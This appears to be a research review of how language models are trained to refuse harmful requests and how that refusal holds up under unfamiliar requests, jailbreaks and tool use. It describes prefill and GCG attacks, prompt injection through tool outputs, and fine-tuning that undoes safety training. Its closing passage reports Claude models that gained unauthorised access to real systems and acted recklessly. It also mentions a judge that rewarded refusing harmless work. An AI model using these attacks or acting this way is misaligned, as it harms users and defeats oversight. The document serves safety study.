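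Kumar and colleagues tested two of the attacks on about 400 requests each. A prefill attack writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, while GCG adds a string of 20 optimised tokens to the request. They optimised the GCG strings against the original models and then reused them, which makes the attack easier to resist than a fresh one. The other three attacks adapted to each trained model but covered only 40 requests. The curriculum lowered the success rate of every attack on every model, though the reduction on LLaMA was within the variation between seeds for an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

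Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the answers as harmful or harmless. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers labeled harmless. The true rates of harmful answers are therefore probably a little higher for all methods.

Over-refusal barely changed, so the lower rates did not come from refusing more of everything. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, over-refusal was 0.3% for LLaMA, 0.0% for Qwen and 1.1% for Yi, compared with 0.1%, 0.0% and 1.6% after standard DPO. General ability fell slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than after standard DPO.

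### How different were the test requests?

Kumar and colleagues measured the shift in two ways. First, they sorted all the requests by type of harm. Seven categories, including malware, fraud and economic harm, were each less than 5% of the training data. Together they made up 14% of the training requests but 39% of the test requests.

| Harm categories | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
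|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of training data each | 29.7% | 7.5% | 22.2 | 75% |
| 5% or more each | 16.5% | 4.4% | 12.1 | 73% |

The curriculum reduced the rate of harmful responses by almost twice as many percentage points in the rare categories, but by about three-quarters in both groups. The larger gain in rare categories therefore mostly reflects the higher rate that standard DPO left there, and doesn't show that the curriculum is especially good at covering gaps in the data. Encouragingly, the benefit didn't shrink in categories with little training data. For malware and cyberattacks, which made up only 2.1% of training requests, harmful responses fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

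These category figures average 5.6% for the curriculum, lower than its three-seed average on each of the three test collections. They probably come from different runs, so they are better evidence of the pattern across categories than of the exact rates.

The other measurement used a classifier to distinguish test requests from training requests by their embeddings. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random test request as more test-like than a random training request, was between 0.964 and 0.998. When the classifier compared two halves of the training data, the AUC was 0.503, about chance.

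This confirms that the distributions differ, but the classifier may partly be detecting style. The training requests that Kumar and colleagues print are questions, while their examples from AdvBench are commands, such as to write a script that spreads malware. A model might easily refuse a familiar kind of harm in a new phrasing, so the breakdown by category is better evidence of how difficult the shift is. All of these tests used chat, where the model can only write an answer, so they did not cover requests that a model could carry out with tools.

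### Which part of the curriculum helped

Staged-Competence combines several changes, and comparing it with three partial versions helps separate their effects. Sequential shows the pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard. Sqrt-Competence applies the square-root sampling rule to the whole dataset in one stage. Curri-DPO uses three buckets and updates the reference model between buckets, but shuffles the pairs within each one.

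Curri-DPO adapts a method that Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues described in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences* (2024). They made several pairs from ranked answers to each prompt and trained on them from easy to hard. On tests of general helpfulness, this improved on standard DPO by up to 7.5%. But standard DPO had only one pair per prompt, so the gain could come from the additional pairs as well as from their order. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every method the same pairs.

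The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Method | Order of pairs | New reference between stages | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Harmful responses, out of distribution | Prefill success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Shuffled | No | 86.2% | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 86.3% | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled within each | Yes | 88.1% | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
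| Sqrt-Competence | Square-root sampling | No | 86.2% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, square-root sampling within each | Yes | 88.0% | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

Ordering alone lowered the harmful response rate by about 4 points, training in stages with a new reference by about 4.5, and square-root sampling by 9.7. The effects of stages and square-root sampling were nearly additive. Square-root sampling still lowered the rate by about 9 points when combined with stages, and stages lowered it by 4 to 4.5 points with or without square-root sampling.

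In-distribution accuracy rose by about 2 points with stages and a new reference model but didn't change with square-root sampling, which had the larger effect out of distribution. A developer who chose between these methods by accuracy on held-out pairs would have picked Curri-DPO, even though its harmful response rate was almost twice that of Staged-Competence.

Most of the apparent advantage of square-root sampling comes from Qwen, where it lowered the harmful response rate by 19.4 points, while ordering alone and Curri-DPO each lowered it by about 4. On average across LLaMA and Yi, the three partial methods lowered the rate by 4.5 to 4.8 points, and the full method lowered it by 8.0. With three models, it's hard to tell whether Qwen is the exception or the sampling rule often matters that much.

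Sequential is the cleanest test of order because it differs from standard DPO only in the order of the training pairs. It had a lower harmful response rate than standard DPO in all nine combinations of model and test collection. But Kumar and colleagues didn't train any model from hard to easy, so we can't tell whether putting the easy pairs first matters. Keeping similar pairs together might help in either direction.

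Square-root sampling changes the mix of pairs as well as their order. Easy pairs enter the pool earlier than hard pairs, so the program draws the easy ones more often. If the schedule lasts for all of training, the hardest third of the pairs gets 11% of the draws and the hardest tenth gets only about 1%, which comes close to removing the hardest pairs.

This could help in itself, because a pair may be hard because its label is wrong or its two answers are almost equally good. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) notes that some researchers filter out such pairs because they can harm DPO, but argues that the preferred answers are still useful if the model learns to imitate them directly. To separate the effect of the mix of pairs from that of their order, Kumar and colleagues could train a model on shuffled pairs, with each appearing as often as it does under square-root sampling.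 If that model did equally well, the benefit would come from the mix and not from the curriculum.

This imbalance between buckets is smaller in Staged-Competence. If its stages are equally long, the hardest third gets a third of the draws, although the hardest pairs within each bucket are still rare. It also did better than Sqrt-Competence on all nine combinations, so showing fewer hard pairs overall can't be the whole explanation.

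### Does a new reference just loosen the penalty?

DPO penalises the model for moving away from its reference. If the reference changes too, the model can end up further from where it started, and it might refuse more often only because it has changed more. In that case, a developer could get the same benefit by lowering β.

The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect could be. After one stage, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). If each stage's best policy becomes the next stage's reference and the preferences stay the same, the best policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(2r/β) after two stages and π_ref × exp(3r/β) after three. Three stages with a β of 0.1 would therefore have the same solution as a single stage with a β of about 0.033. This is only a rough guide, because real training stops before it reaches these solutions and each stage of Staged-Competence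 has different pairs.

A measurement by Kumar and colleagues fits this account. They calculated how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Summed over the answer, the drop was about three times as large after Staged-Competence as after standard DPO, so the model had moved much further from its starting point, at least on unsafe answers. They compared only these two methods, so some of the extra movement may be due to the sampling rule.

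Changing the reference model also resets every margin to 0 and the factor σ(−margin) to 0.5. For a pair whose margin was 3, this makes its effect on the model's update about ten times stronger. Kumar and colleagues saw the model's margins jump at the start of each stage and attributed this to the new, harder pairs. But the reset could speed up learning even on pairs the model had already seen.

But the looser penalty can't explain most of the improvement, because Sqrt-Competence achieved 9.7 of the 13.6 points while keeping its original reference throughout and using the same β.

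Earlier research also suggests that updating the reference model does more than let the trained model move further from its starting point. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) updated the reference during training without ordering the data. They trained a small model at several values of β and compared the quality of its answers at equal distances from the starting model. Fixed and updated references did about equally well at short distances, but quality fell sooner with a fixed reference as the distance grew, so lowering β alone did not match updating the reference. The quality score covered coherence, correctness and helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so it isn't a test of refusal.

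Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct comparison in *sDPO*. They divided their data into two parts and updated the reference model between them. The model averaged 74.31 on four general benchmarks when the easier dataset came first, but 72.56 when the data was divided randomly, about the same as with standard DPO (72.67). In this experiment, updating the reference helped only when combined with an easy-to-hard order. Gorbatovski and colleagues, by contrast, found clear gains from updating alone, perhaps because they updated far more often, in some runs every 32 training steps. Neither result is about safety, and the sDPO comparison seems to rest on one run of each version.

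*TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that updating the reference can also amplify errors in later stages, because mistakes learned from mislabelled pairs become part of the next reference. Kumar and colleagues probably reduced this risk by using cleaned data. Running standard DPO on the same data with a β of about 0.03, and measuring how far each model moved, would show how much of the remaining 4 points comes from the looser penalty.

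### Safety beyond the first few tokens

Prefill attacks work well on many models because safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). When they gave harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Without safety training, the same model answered 68.6% of harmful requests harmfully. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. The model had learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making those first few words more likely.

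Qi and colleagues compared models with and without safety training on harmful answers, one token at a time. Their predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less for later ones. As the researchers supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training can also undo the protection quickly. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the predictions for the first tokens most.

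Much of this comes from the training data. When people write example refusals, they refuse from the start rather than partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once these reliably begin with a refusal, it almost never has to recover from a harmful beginning. Qi and colleagues therefore added examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made models more resistant to attacks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead takes the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserts it again partway through an answer. The model's internal state at that point clearly indicates whether the text is harmful.

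A curriculum might extend refusal further into the answer without such additions. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the success rate of prefill attacks on Qwen fell from 60.0% with standard DPO to 23.5% with Staged-Competence. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens 20 to 100 in unsafe answers by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Staged-Competence lowered it by 9.0, which makes a typical token about 8,000 times less likely.

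Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment, but the curriculum seems to have strengthened the suppression by a similar factor throughout the answer, without shifting it towards later tokens. The effect grew by a factor of 2.7 on tokens 20 to 100 and by about 3 on the whole answer. The stronger suppression still helps against prefill attacks, because a model that has already written 20 harmful tokens is less likely to continue.

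Large drops in probability could also be a side effect of DPO, which, as Gorbatovski and colleagues note, often makes preferred answers less likely along with rejected ones and moves the probability to text outside the training data. Measuring the probability of safe and unrelated answers over the same number of tokens would show how specific the suppression is to harmful answers. The near-zero over-refusal and modest loss on MMLU suggest that any general damage was limited.

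### Models that already refuse, and noisier data

Most developers who download an open model start with one that already refuses many requests. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original releases of their three models, and the curriculum improved only slightly on standard DPO because few harmful responses remained to eliminate. Averaged over the same three test collections, the harmful response rate was 2.1% with standard DPO and 1.3% with the curriculum. The largest change was for LLaMA on SORRY-Bench, from 6.7% to 3.8%. These results came from single runs and didn't include the jailbreak attacks, where a model with existing safety training might have had more room to improve.

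The main results therefore apply best to teaching refusal to a model that lacks it. Even there, an abliterated model is an imperfect substitute for one that never had safety training. It may retain some ability to recognise harm, which could make refusal easier to relearn.

Another test used 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, a larger and noisier collection. The curriculum lowered Qwen's harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but LLaMA's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. LLaMA's rate was much lower, at 22.2%, after standard DPO on the smaller, cleaned dataset. The two datasets differ in more than cleanliness, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that fixing bad pairs may improve safety more than reordering them.

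The curriculum also reduced the amount of data needed. With 75% of the cleaned pairs, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on the full set for both models tested. With 50%, it still beat standard DPO on LLaMA but did worse on Qwen.

The curriculum's advantage grew with model size in a comparison of three Qwen3 models. The harmful response rate fell by 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. However, each size had only one run, and single runs can be misleading. The 8-billion-parameter model had a harmful response rate of 4.0% after the curriculum in this comparison, but averaged 13.3% over three seeds in the main experiment, which used slightly less training data. No model tested had more than 9 billion parameters, and all of them used LoRA, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in wide use or to training that changes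 all the weights.

### A curriculum over rewards

A curriculum can also adapt while a language model learns from its own answers, rather than from fixed pairs as in DPO. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Another language model scores every answer on eight qualities, such as correctness, fluency and instruction following. SPARD changes the weights of these scores during training, so its curriculum covers goals as well as data.

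The program regularly estimates each score's gain, which is its improvement minus a deduction for variability. It then multiplies each score's weight by exp(η × gain) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose all eight weights are 12.5%, only fluency has a gain, of 0.2, and η is 3, the value used in the experiments. Fluency's weight rises to 20.7% and the others fall to 11.3% each. The program also gives more weight to the types of prompt whose answers differ most on the qualities it currently weights most heavily, because those prompts give the clearest signal.

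Compared with fixed, equal weights, SPARD raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 50.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.2 to 63.7 for Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks cover reasoning, coding, writing and chat, but not harmful responses, attacks or over-refusal. None of the eight scores is for safety either, so the study provides no evidence about whether a self-paced curriculum makes refusal more robust.

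Adding a safety score to SPARD could be counterproductive, because SPARD gives more weight to whichever scores are improving fastest. If a model still answered 20% of harmful requests but had stopped getting safer, the safety score would lose weight whenever another score improved. A Lagrangian method would instead keep raising the weight on safety for as long as the model exceeded its limit on harmful answers.

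## Tests of refusal in settings unlike the training data

Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate on unfamiliar requests, but Kumar and colleagues tested it only in chat. If refusal doesn't carry over to tool use, a curriculum that improves it in chat may do little to prevent harmful actions.

### The same request with and without tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested this on eight open-weight models. They used the same harmful requests throughout, taken from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that require tools, and changed the instructions and the available tools. The table shows refusal rates, including those for the models with the largest and smallest drops.

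| Setting | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Instructions for an agent, but no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools visible, but instructions to reply in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| Tools visible, with instructions to use them | 53% | 10% | 78% |

Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference to how often it refused. It refused less often when tools were present, even though it was supposed to reply in words, and less often still when the instructions called for tool use.

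A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Qwen3-32B refused 97% of requests in chat but only 30% with tools, while Ministral-3-8B refused 73% in chat and 45% with tools. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In two of the three families tested at two sizes, the refusal rate fell more from chat to tools for the larger model.

The chat tests used another language model to judge the answers, while the tool tests used a program that checked for calls to the functions the harmful task needed. In the tool tests, a model that tried to comply but made no usable call would count as refusing, so the real gap could be even larger.

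When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' internal activations, so the models had not simply failed to notice the harm. But the signal of harm had to be stronger than in chat before a model refused.

Refusal can weaken even when a model's tools do nothing dangerous. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, labelling objects and running code on the image. With tools, every model's rate of failing to refuse rose on all three benchmarks. The increase averaged 5.7 percentage points and ranged from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

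The content of the tool results seems to have little effect on the failure rate. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). Takehi and colleagues suspect that the original request loses influence as tool results accumulate after it. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6% on average, which supports this explanation.

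A model can also refuse in words while carrying out the request with a tool. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes cases where GPT-5.2 blanked out personal data in its written answer but passed the real data to a tool. The paper's proposed explanation is that safety training mostly shapes text and that choosing tool calls is partly a separate process.

Refusal training on text alone sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot with only one random seed and no tool calls in the training data. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models also learned to avoid harmful tool calls and still handled the harmless requests in the test. The same recipe failed on other models. Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using tools for harmless requests.

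Safety instructions in the prompt help too, but not equally for all models. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), these instructions reduced the gap between refusal in text and safety in tool calls from 0.25 to 0.03 for a Gemma model and from 0.37 to 0.11 for a Llama model. A Qwen model still had a gap of 0.39 with the instructions.

### Training an agent to check before it acts

Another option is to train refusal directly on tool tasks. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* with a method called MOSAIC. They start from the claim that models which refuse in chat often comply once the task involves tools, and they support it with earlier studies rather than their own tests.

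At each turn, a MOSAIC agent writes a plan and can add a safety check, in which it considers risks such as irreversible effects or exposure of private data. It then calls a tool, gives a final answer or calls a refusal tool that ends the task. The agent learns when to add a safety check.

The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some are harmful, some are harmless, and others can be done either safely or unsafely. Training repeats these steps:

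1. The agent attempts the same task four times.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o, compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win earns 1 point and a tie half a point, so each attempt scores between 0 and 3.
3. The program adds up to 2 points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens.
4. GRPO, the algorithm that SPARD also uses, makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely.

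Comparing whole attempts lets the judge consider when the agent refused. One agent may refuse immediately, while another follows a malicious instruction for several steps and then stops. Both end in refusal, so a score based only on the outcome could be the same for both.

The judge's scores are not always sensible. In one example, the user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a relevant file scored 2.5, a refusal scored 2, and two answers from general knowledge scored 1 and 0.5. The judge ranked the refusal above both of those answers, even though its instructions were that agents should not refuse harmless tasks. Enough errors like this could teach an agent to over-refuse.

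The scores are also purely relative. The scores of four attempts always add up to 6 points, so the least harmful of four harmful attempts can score as high as the best of four safe ones. MOSAIC therefore has no equivalent of a cost limit.

MOSAIC doesn't use a curriculum: it trains on the same set of tasks in each iteration, without sorting them by difficulty or changing the mix. Its results can therefore show whether refusal carries over to new tool tasks, but not whether a curriculum would help. Researchers could test this by training one agent on the tasks in random order and another from easiest to hardest, then evaluating both on the same new benchmarks.

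### How MOSAIC agents did on new tasks

Agarwal and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on other benchmarks without further training. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one of similar difficulty. Agent Security Bench plants a malicious instruction in either the user's message or a tool's output, and also includes harmless tasks. The table shows results before and after training. The harm score is the average of a grader's ratings over all harmful tasks.

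| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Attack success, instruction in user's message | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Attack success, instruction in tool's output | 40% → 33% | 46% → 43% | 28% → 39% |
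| Agent Security Bench: harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

Qwen2.5's safety improved the most. Its harm score halved, mainly because the share of harmful tasks it attempted fell from 26% to 13%. Phi-4 became less safe on every measure of harm, but it had been refusing 43% of harmless tasks before training.

Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on harmful ones gives a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes the two. The difference rose from 61 to 72 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 51 to 69 for Phi-4, but fell from 73 to 66 for Qwen3. Phi-4's difference rose even though it refused fewer harmful tasks than before, and Qwen3's fell even though it refused more.

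Qwen3 improved mainly at finishing harmless tasks, because it stopped getting stuck in long loops of reasoning. It wrote a safety check on only 0.1% of turns in AgentHarm, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5 and 30.5% for Phi-4, so the checks can hardly explain its results.

The benefits of the training partly carried over to privacy, which has less in common with the other tests. On PrivacyLens, which measures whether an agent reveals sensitive information while using tools, Qwen2.5's leakage rate fell from 32% to 26% and its answers became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's leakage fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness score dropped from 0.87 to 0.76.

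These benchmarks differ from the training data in their tools, tasks and environments. But the training tasks also involved tools and included harmful requests and planted instructions, so the results are evidence of transfer from some tool tasks to others, not from chat to tool use.

A model may also benefit from the MOSAIC format without training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instructions and the refusal tool, its harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07. The three smaller models already wrote some safety checks before training, so their results mostly reflect the training.

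### Which parts of MOSAIC mattered

Two further versions of Qwen2.5 each left out part of the method. One could still plan and refuse but had no separate safety check. The other used a judge that rated each attempt individually as appropriate or inappropriate.

| Version of Qwen2.5 | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harm score | Attack success, user's message | Attack success, tool's output |
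|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOSAIC | 87% | 15% | 0.09 | 42% | 33% |
| No separate check | 59% | 7% | 0.12 | 49% | 24% |
| Attempts rated singly | 79% | 10% | 0.14 | 51% | 44% |

Without the separate check, the agent refused far fewer harmful tasks. In Agarwal and colleagues' figures, it was also more vulnerable than the full method to instructions planted in the user's message, but it was better at resisting those planted in a tool's output. Their claim that this version was more vulnerable to planted instructions is therefore only partly supported.

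Comparing attempts in pairs led to less harm and fewer successful attacks than rating them one at a time. However, the agent also refused both harmful and harmless tasks more often, and the gap between the two refusal rates was similar under both methods (72 and 69 points). The judge may have increased the agent's general caution more than its ability to recognise harm. These results cover one model, with no measure of spread across random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

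### Cost limits for language models

Researchers can also state language-model safety as a CMDP. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the constraints cover harmful behaviour. The best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm, then applies PPO-Lagrangian to the two, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains. As with the robot's mix of floors, the expected cost can exceed the limit if users make more of the requests the model handles badly.

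*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) protects against a different problem, error in the estimated cost. Its method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, then tests the model's safety before accepting it. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and a model averages 0.03 on 1,000 test requests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts its true average below about 0.07 with 95% confidence. The model would pass a limit of 0.1 but fail a limit of 0.05. This confidence applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test requests, and only to harm that the cost model can detect.

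*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) addresses shift more directly. Its method learns the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour, so a designer doesn't have to write them. The experiment uses a five-by-five grid described in sentences such as "You are in room (1, 2)". The agent has to cross from one corner to the other without entering a danger zone, and a second danger zone appears after 100 rounds of training.

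The agent learns a table of the estimated probability that each move leads into danger. It then maximises reward minus 0.5 times that probability. Because this penalty is fixed, the experiment doesn't enforce the cost limit included in the paper's theory. Chua and colleagues compared the learned constraint with no constraint and with a correct, hand-written one, over ten trials each. They repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a small language model, as the agent.

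| Agent and constraint | Violations per episode, one danger zone | Violations per episode, two danger zones | Safe arrivals, two danger zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, none | 1.76 | 2.59 | 19% |
| Table, hand-written | 1.10 | 1.86 | 21% |
| Table, learned | 0.83 | 1.52 | 23% |
| DistilBERT, none | 1.34 | 2.18 | 29% |
| DistilBERT, hand-written | 0.08 | 0.04 | 90% |
| DistilBERT, learned | 0 | 0 | 20% |

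With the simple table agent, the learned constraint resulted in the fewest violations after the change, but the difference between it and the hand-written constraint is within the variation expected from ten trials. Violations rose by 83% when the second danger zone appeared.

With the learned constraint, DistilBERT had no violations but reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. The spread between trials is consistent with two runs that always succeeded and eight that never did. With the hand-written constraint, it reached the goal 90% of the time with very few violations. The learned constraint seems to have prevented violations largely by keeping the agent from pursuing the goal.

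The agents also kept training after the second danger zone appeared, with new examples that took it into account. The experiment therefore shows that agents can adapt to a known change, but it does not test whether a finished policy stays safe after an unfamiliar one. Adding a danger zone partway through training resembles a curriculum, but no agent trained with both zones from the start, so the effect of introducing them in order is unknown. Because the task was navigation, the results provide little evidence about refusing harmful requests.

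### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate counts only the answers a model gave, but a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and some may be harmful even if the most likely one is a refusal. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate the probability of harmful answers by following at most two likely next tokens at each step, to a depth of eight tokens. This gives up to 2^8 = 256 beginnings of answers. They use another language model to label each beginning as harmful or safe, then add up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

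In one study, four models received 100 harmful requests. None gave a harmful answer when it always chose the most likely next token. But chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer was then 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. If a request has a 0.211 chance of a harmful answer, asking five times gives a 69% chance of at least one, compared with 1% if the chance is 0.002.

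Eight tokens are often too few to show whether an answer will be harmful, and the method ignores less likely tokens. Kapoor and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against full answers, sampling 100 answers for each of many altered versions of 30 requests. The rank correlation between the estimates and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, so the estimates are informative but imprecise. Measuring the probability of a harmful answer before and after a curriculum would show whether the curriculum made harmful answers less likely overall or only changed the most likely answer.

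The choice of test requests also matters. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports evidence from one open-weight model that safety training generalises less broadly than the model's capabilities do.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models reasoned in a biased way about signs that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. In the most serious case, the model clearly identified evidence of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the model saw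 the same tool outputs one at a time, they judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. Pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this severe, and Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem. In later simulations of a similar exercise, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The assessment did not compare training orders, so it is not evidence for or against curricula.
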